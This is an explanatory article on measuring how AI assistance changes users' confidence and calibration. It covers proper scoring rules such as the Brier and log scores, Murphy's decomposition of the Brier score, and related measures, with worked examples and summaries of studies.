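# Scoring users' calibration before and after AI assistance

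## What is a user's calibration, and why score it as well as the answers?

Calibration is how closely the probabilities people give to statements match how often those statements are true. If someone calls a hundred statements 70% likely and about seventy are true, they are well calibrated. Meteorologists and psychologists measured calibration for decades before AI assistants existed, mainly to find out how much to trust a forecast or diagnosis. AI assistants give researchers a new reason to measure it, because a person who consults one may keep the same answers but become much more confident in them. To detect this, researchers need to collect users' probabilities as well as their answers, before and after the help, and they need a way to score the probabilities.

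### Oskamp's case file

The classic demonstration that confidence can grow without accuracy comes from clinical psychology. In *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (1982, a reprint of a 1965 study), Oskamp observed that psychologists usually grow much more confident between first approaching a case and writing the report, and he wanted to know whether their accuracy grows too.

According to Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates read the case of "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old man, in four parts. The first part introduced him as a war veteran working in a floral decorating studio. The next three covered his childhood, his school and college years, and his army service and later life. After each part, the readers answered the same set of questions, which drew on facts from the case but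 called for a general impression of Kidd's personality. Each question had five options, and after each answer the reader estimated the chance that it was right, from 20% (a blind guess) to 100%.

After the first part, the readers got 26% of the questions right and were on average 33% sure, which is fairly close. As they read more of the file, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not rise significantly, and by the end more than 90% of them were overconfident. Oskamp pooled the three groups' ratings because they did not differ significantly, though with eight psychologists and six undergraduates he could have detected only a large difference. The study also used only one man's file and one set of questions.

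The extra reading made Oskamp's readers more confident, but their marks stayed rather similar across the four stages. If he had collected only the answers, he would naturally have concluded that the reading did nothing. The change in confidence matters because it can affect what a clinician does next. A clinician who gives a diagnosis one chance in three will probably run more tests or ask a colleague, but one who is nearly certain of it probably won't, even with no better grounds for the diagnosis.

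An AI assistant puts its users in much the same position as Oskamp's readers. They get a lot of fluent, relevant-looking text, which can make an answer feel well supported even if it doesn't help them choose the right one. Two studies show signs of this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw its explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not improve further. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), an experiment on classifying news articles, people agreed with the reference labels 47% of the time before the AI's help and about 50% after it, while their confidence rose in every condition.

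Counting right answers catches some kinds of harm. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compared people who had access to AI advice, most of it wrong, with people who had none. When nothing was at stake, the people with AI answered more questions and got fewer right. But a second measurement is needed to catch cases where people get as many answers right, or even more, while becoming more confident than their results justify.

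### The vocabulary

A *probability judgment* is a number from 0 to 1 that a person gives for how likely a statement is to be true. For example, someone might give 0.2, or 20%, to "absinthe is a precious stone" (it is a liqueur). A single judgment is hard to fault. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) argues that a person who gives 0.7 to a statement that proves false has not necessarily made a mistake, since 0.7 allows a 30% chance that the statement is false. But if the same person gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 of them are true, their judgments are badly wrong.

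*Calibration* is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated person gives many statements an 80% chance of being true, about 80% of them are true in the long run. The person is overconfident if only 70% are true and underconfident if 95% are. Because calibration is a property of many judgments together, Plous says that measuring it reliably takes hundreds of them. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned against relying on a few questions that mislead nearly everyone, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, because no one can appear well calibrated on those.

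*Overconfidence* is average confidence minus the share of answers that are right, when the difference is above zero. In one experiment that Plous describes, people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time and on average 68% sure, so they were overconfident by 15 points. This single number is convenient, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, someone might be 60% sure of half their answers and 100% sure of the rest, and get 80% right in each half. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so their overconfidence is zero, even though they are underconfident by 20 points on the first half and overconfident by 20 points on the second.

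*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, however high or low the probabilities are overall. Someone who is right 50% of the time when 70% sure, 60% of the time when 80% sure, and 70% of the time when 90% sure is overconfident by 20 points at every level, but their confidence is still informative because their surer answers are more likely to be right. Someone who gives 50% to every statement on a list where half are true is perfectly calibrated, but their probabilities don't help distinguish the true statements from the false ones.

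A person can be well calibrated without knowing much. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) define ability as what people know and calibration as "how well they know what they know". They measure ability by how often a person's judgments fall on the right side of 50%. Both matter for work with AI. In their experiment, 732 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, some of them with an AI's estimate. Among people of equal ability, those with better calibration gained more from the AI: an increase of one standard deviation in calibration went with a 20% larger benefit. This makes sense because people who overrate their own judgment will override a good AI when they should defer to it, and people who underrate their judgment will defer to a poor one.

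*Overreliance* is following AI advice when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. The opposite error is rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls this *under-reliance* and examines how researchers measure both errors.

Overreliance differs from overconfidence in that it describes what people do rather than how sure they are. A user can adopt a wrong answer from the AI while giving it only a 55% chance of being correct, and another can ignore the AI's correct answer while being 95% sure of a wrong one. Overreliance is also hard to detect from final answers alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that measures based on agreement with the AI do not separate people who relied on it from people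 who already thought the same. Recording users' judgments before they see the AI's output helps to distinguish the two groups.

### Four things that go by the name of "confidence"

Researchers use the word "confidence" for the answers to at least four different questions. With absinthe again as the example, a researcher might ask:

- How likely is it that absinthe is a precious stone? (the probability that a statement is true)
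- Is absinthe a precious stone or a liqueur, and how likely is it that your choice is right? (the probability that one's own answer is right)
- The AI's answer is "a liqueur". How likely is it that this is right? (the probability that the AI's answer is right)
- You have now answered fifty questions like this. How many did you get right? (an estimate of one's total score)

When a person gives a probability for a statement, for an answer or for the AI's answer, a researcher can check each judgment against the facts and see which ones were too confident. An estimate of how many answers were right gives only one number per person to compare with the true total, and errors on individual questions can cancel out. A user who gets five of ten questions right, and guesses five, has made a perfect estimate, even if the five answers they felt most certain about were all wrong.

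Asking for a rating instead of a probability creates a similar difficulty. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, mean confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after participants read the AI's explanations. But a rating of 3.81 doesn't correspond to any particular share of right answers, so it cannot show how overconfident the participants were.

Results about one of the four do not carry over to another, which causes trouble when people compare studies. Probabilities for statements and probabilities for one's own answers seem the most similar. With two options, a researcher can convert one into the other. Caplin and colleagues, for example, treat a 20% chance that a person is over 21 as 80% confidence that the person is not. But the averages still mean different things. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), novices judged how likely it was that images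 of white blood cells showed cancer. At the start, their average probability of cancer was slightly below the share of cancerous cells, but their individual probabilities were far too extreme, meaning closer to 0 and 1 than their skill warranted. A researcher who compared only those two figures would have found mild underestimation and missed that the novices were much too certain in both directions.

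Confidence in the AI's answer is different from confidence in one's own. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a language model's explanations and asked for the probability that the model's answer was correct. Longer explanations raised that probability without helping people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, which is Oskamp's pattern in a new setting. But the study measured trust in the model. Participants gave no judgment before they saw the explanation, and they weren't asked how sure they were of the answers they then chose. In the multiple-choice experiments they picked the model's answer 82% of the time, and in those cases the model and the participant have the same chance of being right. In the other cases the chances can differ widely. For example, someone who overrules the AI might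 give its answer a 30% chance of being right and their own answer 60%.

Estimates of total scores are the easiest to misread, because a headline such as "AI users overestimate themselves" could rest either on those estimates or on users' confidence in single answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) recounts an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues with questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, in which people working with an AI overestimated their scores by about 4 points. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who had used an AI scored about half a point more than they had predicted on a final test worth six points. The experimenters separately analysed these people's confidence in each answer, which was higher for right answers than for wrong ones more often than chance would produce. The two experiments used different tasks, so the two errors in total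 scores do not contradict each other, and neither shows whether users were too sure of particular answers. Psychologists had found long before, in people working without AI, that the same person can be much too sure of single answers and still estimate fairly accurately how many were right.

### The procedure in outline

Measuring what an assistant does to a user's calibration takes four steps.

1. **Judge.** The participant answers a set of questions without help and gives a probability for each. The researcher knows the true answers, or will know them soon.
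2. **Receive help.** The participant sees the AI's output on those questions, which may be a bare answer, an estimate, an explanation or a whole conversation.
3. **Judge again.** The participant gives a probability for the same questions, in the same form as before.
4. **Compare scores.** The researcher grades both sets of probabilities with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect to do best by stating what they really believe. The usual one is the Brier score, for which lower is better.

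A participant might answer ten questions, get six right, and be 60% sure of each answer. If the participant then talks to an assistant, keeps the same ten answers, and becomes 90% sure of each, the number of correct answers is still six but the Brier score is worse.

Oskamp went through the first three steps, with instalments of a case file in place of the AI, and compared average confidence with accuracy at the end. Most experiments with AI leave out or change a step. Steyvers and colleagues started at the step where people receive help. Caplin and colleagues collected probabilities with and without the AI, but for different photographs, so they could compare performance across the two sets but could not track how any single judgment changed. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, people judged cells before and after exposure to an AI, and the experimenters removed the AI before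 the second round. That design measures what people had learned from the AI, which may differ from how sure they are while its answer is on the screen.

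## How does a proper scoring rule grade a probability judgment?

A scoring rule takes the probability that a person stated and the truth of the matter, and turns them into one number. For a yes/no question, let p be the probability that the person gives to the statement. Researchers mostly use two rules:

- **Brier score:** (1 − p)² if the statement is true, and p² if it is false.
- **Log score:** −ln p if the statement is true, and −ln(1 − p) if it is false, where ln is the natural logarithm.

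Under both rules a perfect score is 0, and higher numbers are worse.

| Stated probability | Brier, if true | Brier, if false | Log, if true | Log, if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

A person's score is the average over all the questions. The participant in the last section who got six answers out of ten right has a Brier score of 0.24 if 60% sure of each answer and 0.33 if 90% sure. The corresponding log scores are 0.67 and 0.98.

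The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted to stop forecasters from "hedging", meaning forecasting something other than what they expected in order to get a better score. His colleagues at the US Weather Bureau tried the score on rain forecasts for several months. He attributed their early complaints to misunderstanding of the method, or to disillusionment at how rarely they could predict rain with much confidence. Brier added up the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his version runs from 0 to 2 and every value is twice the one in the table. Saying 50% to everything scores 0.25 in the table's version and 0.5 in Brier's, so readers can use that score to tell which version a study uses.

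### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Under a proper scoring rule, people never expect a better score for stating a probability other than the one they believe, though they may expect an equal score. If the rule is *strictly proper*, they always expect a worse score.

Suppose someone believes that a statement has probability q of being true, and reports p. They expect a Brier score of (1 − p)² with probability q, and of p² with probability 1 − q. On average that comes to

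q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part, q(1 − q), depends only on the belief, so the report cannot change it. The second part is a square, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so only the honest report gives the lowest expected score. Someone who believes 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9, and 0.30 for reporting 1.

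For the log score, the expected loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). An honest report would have an expected loss of −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). The difference between the two is

KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. To show that it is never negative, we can use the fact that ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Putting p/q and (1 − p)/(1 − q) in place of z gives

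−KL ≤ q(p/q − 1) + (1 − q)((1 − p)/(1 − q) − 1) = (p − q) + (q − p) = 0

The excess loss is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a log score (lower is better) of 0.61 if they report 0.7 and 0.76 if they report 0.9.

These proofs are about honesty, but users whose confidence an AI has inflated may be honest when they say they are 90% sure. The same algebra applies to them if q is the share of statements that turn out true among those a person calls 90% likely. If q is 0.7, the person's average Brier score on those statements is 0.21 + 0.04. The 0.04 is the penalty for the gap between 90% and 70%, and it applies whether or not the person knows about the gap.

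### Measures that reward inflated confidence

The plain distance between the stated probability and the truth may look like a more natural measure than its square. This *absolute error* is 1 − p if the statement is true and p if it is false. It is not proper. Someone who believes q and reports p expects an error of

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p

The expected error changes linearly with the report p, and when the belief q is above 0.5, it falls all the way to p = 1. Someone who believes 0.7 expects an error of 0.42 from an honest report and only 0.30 from claiming certainty. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) calls this rule the linear score and shows that the best report is always 0 or 1. The only exception is a belief of exactly 50%, for which every report does equally well.

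Absolute error would reward overconfidence in a study of AI assistance. Consider a participant who gets six of ten answers right both before and after assistance, but whose confidence in each answer rises from 60% to 90%. Their average absolute error falls from 0.48 to 0.42, so a researcher who used this measure would conclude that the assistant had helped, even though the participant's calibration had worsened.

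Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives a stranger case. An urn contains a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. A person who gives each colour a probability of one third has a total absolute error of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A person who gives each colour a probability of zero has a total of 1. Absolute error therefore gives the better, lower score to the person who is certain that no ball will be drawn, even though one must be.

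Counting right answers is also a scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, list it as the zero-one score and note that it is proper but not strictly proper. Someone who believes an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right can expect the same score for reporting 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99, because all three pick the same answer, so the rule neither rewards nor penalizes exaggeration.

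### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

There are infinitely many proper rules, and one recipe produces all of them. It starts with a convex function G, which is a curve that never dips below any of its tangent lines. If G′ is the slope of the curve, the rule gives a loss of

- −G(p) − (1 − p)G′(p) if the statement is true
- −G(p) + pG′(p) if it is false

Choosing G(p) = −p(1 − p) gives the Brier score, and G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) gives the log score.

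Someone who believes q and reports p has an expected loss of −[G(p) + (q − p)G′(p)]. The part in brackets is the height, at q, of the tangent that touches the curve at p. Tangents never rise above the curve, so this height is greatest, and the expected loss lowest, when p = q, which makes these rules proper. Any other report raises the expected loss by the gap at q between the curve and the tangent, which is (p − q)² for the Brier score and the Kullback-Leibler divergence for the log score.

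The argument also works in reverse. Under any proper rule, the expected reward for a fixed report (the expected loss with its sign reversed) is a straight line when plotted against the person's belief. An honest report earns the highest expected reward at each belief, so its expected reward follows the highest points of these lines, which form a convex curve. Every proper rule therefore corresponds to such a curve, except for some with infinite losses in unusual places.

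According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy in 1956 described the proper rules for questions with a finite number of possible answers, Hendrickson and Buehler extended his result in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery completed the proof in the 2007 version of their paper. Savage, also in 1971, gave the form that Gneiting and Raftery made rigorous for questions with finitely many answers.

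### Choosing a rule means choosing which errors matter

Many scoring rules are proper, so a researcher needs a reason to pick one. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) connects proper rules to simple choices between two actions, and Levinstein explains the connection using an umbrella as an example.

Alice is deciding whether to take her umbrella. If she leaves it at home, she loses 4 units if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. If she takes it, she loses 1 unit if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. When she gives rain a probability of p, her expected loss is 2 − p with the umbrella and 4p without it, so she should take it when p is above 0.4. She therefore takes the umbrella whether she thinks rain is 50% or 95% likely.

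Levinstein then subtracts the costs that Alice cannot avoid and rescales the rest. She loses 0.6 if she leaves the umbrella and it rains, and 0.4 if she takes it and it stays dry. More generally, a person who acts only when their probability is above some threshold t loses 1 − t by failing to act when the statement is true, and t by acting when it is false. This is a crude scoring rule with a single threshold. Schervish's theorem is about what happens when we add up these crude rules over every threshold, giving each one a weight w(t):

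- loss if the statement is true = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, for t from p to 1
- loss if it is false = ∫ t w(t) dt, for t from 0 to p

The result is always a proper rule, and it is strictly proper if no range of thresholds has zero weight. Nearly every proper rule is a mixture of this kind. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score. A weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) at threshold t gives the log score. This weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 11 at 0.9, and about 101 at 0.99.

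Inflated confidence harms only decisions whose thresholds lie between the true frequency and the stated probability. Suppose 70% of a group of statements are true, and an AI moves a user from 0.7 to 0.9 on all of them. Decisions with thresholds below 0.7 or above 0.9 are unchanged. At each threshold t between those values, the user now acts when they should not and loses t − 0.7 on average. Adding up these losses with the Brier weight of 2 gives 0.04, the same (p − q)² as before. For example, a clinician who starts a treatment when at least 80% sure of the diagnosis would now start it too often, while one who waits for 95% would do nothing differently.

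A researcher who cares about one decision can score people on that decision alone. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, show how to do this for any decision task. The researcher works out which action would be best if the reported probability were right, and scores that action. For a yes/no decision, this gives a rule with a single threshold, like Alice's. Hullman and colleagues also point out that a researcher can collect probabilities under one proper rule and grade them with another, because people get their best expected score under both by reporting what they believe. So a study can report both the Brier and the log score for the same answers.

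### Brier or log?

Levinstein thinks the right rule depends on which decisions people expect to face. The Brier score fits someone who might face any threshold with equal probability and equal stakes. The log score fits better when the important decisions lie near 0 and 1. For example, a homeowner who thinks the chance of a fire this year is 1% will pay much more for insurance than one who thinks it is 0.01%. But the fit is imperfect even here, because the log score gives a lot of weight to the difference between one in a million and one in ten million, which hardly affects what anyone does.

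The Brier and log scores differ most on errors made with near-certainty. Someone who assigns 90% to a false statement gets a Brier score of 0.81, and assigning 99% raises it only to 0.98. The Brier score cannot exceed 1. The log score doubles from 2.30 at 90% to 4.61 at 99%, reaches 6.91 at 99.9%, and is infinite at 100%.

The choice of scoring rule can determine whether an AI seems to have helped. Suppose a user gets nine answers out of ten right both before and after assistance, but goes from 80% to 99% sure of each answer. The Brier score improves very slightly, from 0.100 to 0.098, because the user was about as underconfident before as they are overconfident now. The log score gets worse, from 0.36 to 0.47. Both results are valid, because the two rules give different weight to being wrong when almost certain.

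The log score also penalizes overstatement more than understatement. Someone who believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 adds 0.154 to their expected log score, while someone who believes 0.9 and reports 0.7 adds only 0.116. Either error adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery credit Savage with a result that implies the Brier score and its rescaled versions are the only strictly proper rules for yes/no questions with this symmetry.

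The log score is attractive for a study of inflated confidence because it penalizes confident errors heavily. But people do say 100%, and a single wrong answer at 100% makes the whole average infinite. The researcher has to cap the probabilities, and the choice of cap affects the result. On a twenty-question quiz, one such error adds 0.23 to the average if the cap is 99%, and 0.69 if it is 99.9999%. The larger figure is as much as a person would score by answering 50% to every question. The Brier score needs no cap, so it is the safer main measure. The log score is still useful as a second measure, as long as the researcher chooses the cap before seeing the data.

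Neither rule gives a fixed score for knowing nothing. If 30% of the statements on a list are true, someone who says 30% every time has a Brier score of 0.21, and someone who says 50% every time has 0.25, though neither can tell the true statements from the false ones. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that such differences are unavoidable for any proper score that averages separate marks for each question. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they come from exactly the same set of questions. This is a good reason to ask the same questions both times in a before-and-after study.

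### Scores that ordinary users can understand

Researchers can work with a score where lower is better and 0.25 means a guess, but people trying to improve their calibration find such scores confusing. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) describes the scoring Greenberg developed for an online training program called *Calibrate Your Judgment*. In his team's tests, users expected to gain points for right answers, lose points for wrong ones, and get nothing for a pure guess. The usual rules don't work this way. One common version of the quadratic score, which is the Brier score rescaled so that higher is better, gives positive points to anyone who put at least 29% on the correct answer, so a user who was 70% sure of the wrong answer could still gain points.

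Greenberg starts from the log score, reverses its sign so that higher is better, and makes three changes. He subtracts the score of a random guess, so that 50% on a true/false question earns zero. He limits confidence to 99%. Then he rescales the points so that a right answer at 99% earns 10. For a true/false question, a user who is sure of their answer to degree p gets

- 10 × ln(p/0.5) / ln(0.99/0.5) points if the answer is right
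- 10 × ln((1 − p)/0.5) / ln(0.99/0.5) points if it is wrong

| Confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | +4.9 | −7.5 |
| 90% | +8.6 | −23.6 |
| 99% | +10 | −57.3 |

One wrong answer at 99% confidence cancels the points from nearly six right answers at 99%. Someone who is right 70% of the time earns about 1.2 points per question on average by saying 70%, but loses about 1 point per question by saying 90%.

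The rule is still proper, because the amounts that Greenberg subtracts do not depend on the user's report, except at the cap, where a user who is 99.9% sure has to say 99%. Greenberg accepts this exception because people struggle to grasp differences between very small probabilities and would need an unrealistic amount of practice to learn to judge one-in-a-thousand events. He also worries that a few enormous losses could scare users away from high confidence even when it is justified. He believes that quick, readable points speed up learning, but he calls this speculation.

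Greenberg's program also asks for numerical ranges, such as a range that the user is 90% sure contains the number of babies born each day. The standard proper rules for ranges can take points away even when the range contains the true value, which confused his testers. He knowingly gave up propriety and chose rules that give points whenever the true value falls inside the range, although users may then be able to score higher by stating a range they don't quite believe.

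## How can a change in score be divided into knowledge gained and confidence inflated?

A person's Brier score improves when they get better at telling true statements from false ones, and gets worse when their probabilities move away from the actual frequencies. An AI assistant can cause both changes at once, and they can cancel out in the total. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that separates them:

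**Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty**

To use it, a researcher first groups a person's judgments by the probability stated, so that all the 60% judgments are together, all the 70% judgments, and so on. The three terms are then:

- **Calibration error:** the squared gap between the stated probability and the share of statements that are true in each group, averaged over all judgments. The technical literature calls this term "reliability", which is confusing because a lower value is better.
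- **Resolution:** the squared gap between the share of true statements in each group and the share in the whole list, averaged in the same way. Higher is better. Someone who gives every statement the same probability has a resolution of zero.
- **Uncertainty:** ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the share of true statements in the whole list. This term depends only on the list. It is 0.25 when half the statements are true.

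The formula follows from the algebra in the last section. If a person gives probability p to a group of statements and a share q of them are true, their average Brier score on that group is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaging (p − q)² over the groups gives the calibration error. To deal with the rest, let w be the share of all judgments that fall in each group, so that Σwq = ȳ. Then

- Σwq(1 − q) = ȳ − Σwq²
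- Σw(q − ȳ)² = Σwq² − ȳ²

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives Σwq(1 − q) = ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Σw(q − ȳ)², which is uncertainty minus resolution. According to *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026), Sanders had already separated calibration error from everything else. The further split into resolution and uncertainty matters here because it separates what the person knows from how the researcher put together the list.

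*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that other strictly proper scores divide in the same way for questions with any finite number of possible answers. For the log score, the calibration error is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true frequencies and the stated probabilities.

### One user, three possible outcomes

Suppose half the statements on a list are true. Before getting help, a user assigns a probability of 0.6 to half of the statements and 0.4 to the rest. In the first group 60% are true, and in the second 40%, so the user is perfectly calibrated and right 60% of the time. The share of true statements in each group is 10 points from the overall share of 50%, so the resolution is 0.1² = 0.01.

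The user then consults an assistant and becomes much surer. The table shows three ways this could turn out.

| | Says | Right | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before help | 0.6 or 0.4 | 60% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Surer, no more accurate | 0.9 or 0.1 | 60% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Surer, somewhat more accurate | 0.9 or 0.1 | 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
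| Surer, much more accurate | 0.95 or 0.05 | 80% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |

If accuracy stays at 60%, the whole change in score comes from inflated confidence. If accuracy rises to 70%, the user has learned something, but the score still worsens slightly, from 0.24 to 0.25, because the extra knowledge lowers it by 0.03 and the extra confidence raises it by 0.04. A researcher who saw only the two totals might conclude that the assistant had almost no effect.

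If accuracy rises to 80%, the total score improves a lot, which can hide the fact that a user who was perfectly calibrated before is now overconfident by 15 points. The calibration error alone would be just as misleading, because it rose even though the user's judgments improved overall. So a study needs to report both the total and its parts.

Real forecasts can also do better on one part of the score and worse on another. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) used a variant of Murphy's formula to compare rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. Forecasts from the European weather centre's large computer model separated wet days from dry ones better than a simple reference forecast based on past climate (0.044 against 0.032). But their calibration error was three times as large (0.066 against 0.022), and their total score was worse (0.266 against 0.234).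 Giving the overall frequency of rain as the forecast every day would have scored 0.244, which is also better than the model.

A user can eliminate calibration error without learning anything new. If a user who is right 70% of the time gave probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, their score would fall from 0.25 to 0.21. Lowering it further would require better information about the statements.

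### Why the probability should be about the statement

In the worked example, the user gives the probability that each statement is true. A researcher could instead score the probability that the user's own answer is right. The totals would be the same, but the parts would change their meaning:

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before help | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
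| Surer, no more accurate | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Surer, somewhat more accurate | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Surer, much more accurate | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1825 |

The event is now "this answer is right", so the overall frequency is the user's accuracy, and uncertainty becomes accuracy × (1 − accuracy). The gain in knowledge appears in the uncertainty term, which is supposed to describe the list of questions. Resolution is zero throughout because the user is equally sure of every answer. Under this coding, resolution measures whether people are surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, which is worth knowing but isn't a measure of how much they know about the subject.

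It is therefore better to fix the statement in advance and code every judgment as the probability that it is true, so that someone who is 90% sure a statement is false is recorded as 0.1. Caplin and colleagues did this in their study of photographs, where half of the people were over 21. If the statements are also the same before and after the help, uncertainty cancels out:

change in Brier score = change in calibration error − change in resolution

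With a different share of true statements the second time, the score could move even if the user had not changed at all.

### Companion measures and what they miss

Studies of AI assistance often report other measures alongside or instead of the Brier score. Four common ones have the following values in the worked example.

| | Overconfidence | Expected calibration error | AUC | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
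| Before help | 0 points | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Surer, no more accurate | 30 points | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Surer, somewhat more accurate | 20 points | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Surer, much more accurate | 15 points | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

*Signed overconfidence* is the overconfidence measure from the first section, with a minus sign when people are underconfident. Calibration error should be read alongside it because squaring removes the direction of the error. Someone who says 0.6 and is right 80% of the time is underconfident, and someone who says 0.9 and is right 70% of the time is overconfident, but both have a calibration error of 0.04. Signed overconfidence lets opposite errors cancel, and it also changes whenever accuracy changes. If an AI raises a user's accuracy from 70% to 90% while the user stays 90% sure, signed overconfidence falls from 0.2 to 0. For this reason, Caplin and colleagues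 compared people of equal ability when they tested what calibration contributes.

*Expected calibration error* is the average absolute gap between the stated probabilities and the true frequencies, again calculated group by group. It is easy to interpret, since a value of 0.20 means the probabilities are off by 20 points on average. It gives less weight to large gaps than Murphy's squared version does. A 30-point gap on a tenth of the answers and a 3-point gap on all of them both produce 0.03, but the squared error is ten times as large in the first case (0.009 against 0.0009). Expected calibration error ignores discrimination, so answering 50% to everything earns a perfect zero on this list. A researcher who used it alone could therefore give a good rating to an assistant that left users unsure about every answer.

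AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement has a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it stays at 0.60 when the user's confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.9 without any gain in knowledge. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves more generally that a rescaling that never reverses the order of the probabilities leaves the curve unchanged, except where it creates ties. AUC therefore cannot detect inflated confidence, but it is a good check on whether knowledge has changed. Caplin and colleagues' conclusions held when they used it as an alternative measure of ability.

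AUC also detects an error that resolution misses. Suppose an AI misleads the user, who now says 0.9 or 0.1 and is right only 20% of the time. Only 20% of the statements that the user calls 90% likely are true, which is 30 points below the overall 50%, so the resolution is 0.09, the same as for the user who is right 80% of the time. In Murphy's formula, the harm shows up only in the calibration error, which is 0.49. The misled user's accuracy and AUC are both 0.20. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which a judge who is certain and always wrong gets the highest possible resolution. Anyone who interprets a rise in resolution as a gain in knowledge should first check that accuracy or AUC rose too.

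The last measure, α, comes from fitting a curve to the judgments. The *linear-in-log-odds* model assumes that

ln(q/(1 − q)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

where p is the stated probability and q is how often such statements are true. The quantity ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds of p. It is zero at 50% and grows without limit towards 100%. Perfect calibration means α = 1 and β = 0. When α is below 1, the stated probabilities are too close to 0 and 1, so α measures over-extremity. When β is below zero, they are too high across the whole range, and when β is above zero, they are too low. The novices in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* started with an average α of about 0.28. With that value and a β of zero, statements that a person calls 90% likely are true about 65% of the time.

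Fitting the curve means estimating only two numbers, so it takes fewer judgments than estimating a separate frequency for each group. It also distinguishes over-extremity from a general lean towards "true" or "false". But it assumes a particular shape and can miss errors that don't fit it. Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so the researcher has to cap them, as with the log score. α also measures extremity relative to knowledge. If a user always answers 0.9 or 0.1, their α rises from 0.18 to 0.39 when their accuracy goes from 60% to 70%, although their confidence hasn't changed.

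### Undoing the stretch

A researcher can test more directly whether only confidence changed. Suppose the AI's only effect is to multiply the log-odds of every judgment by the same number c, making the user surer of everything. The researcher can then divide the new log-odds by c to recover the old judgments.

In practice, the researcher doesn't know c, but fitting the curve corrects for it. The researcher fits the linear-in-log-odds curve to the judgments before the help and replaces each one with the frequency the curve predicts, then does the same, with a new fit, for the judgments after the help. If the new log-odds are c times the old ones, the new α is the old α divided by c, and the two changes cancel exactly. A common shift towards "true" or "false" also cancels, because β changes to offset it. So when only the scale has changed, both sets of recalibrated judgments are the same, and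 any difference between them must have another cause.

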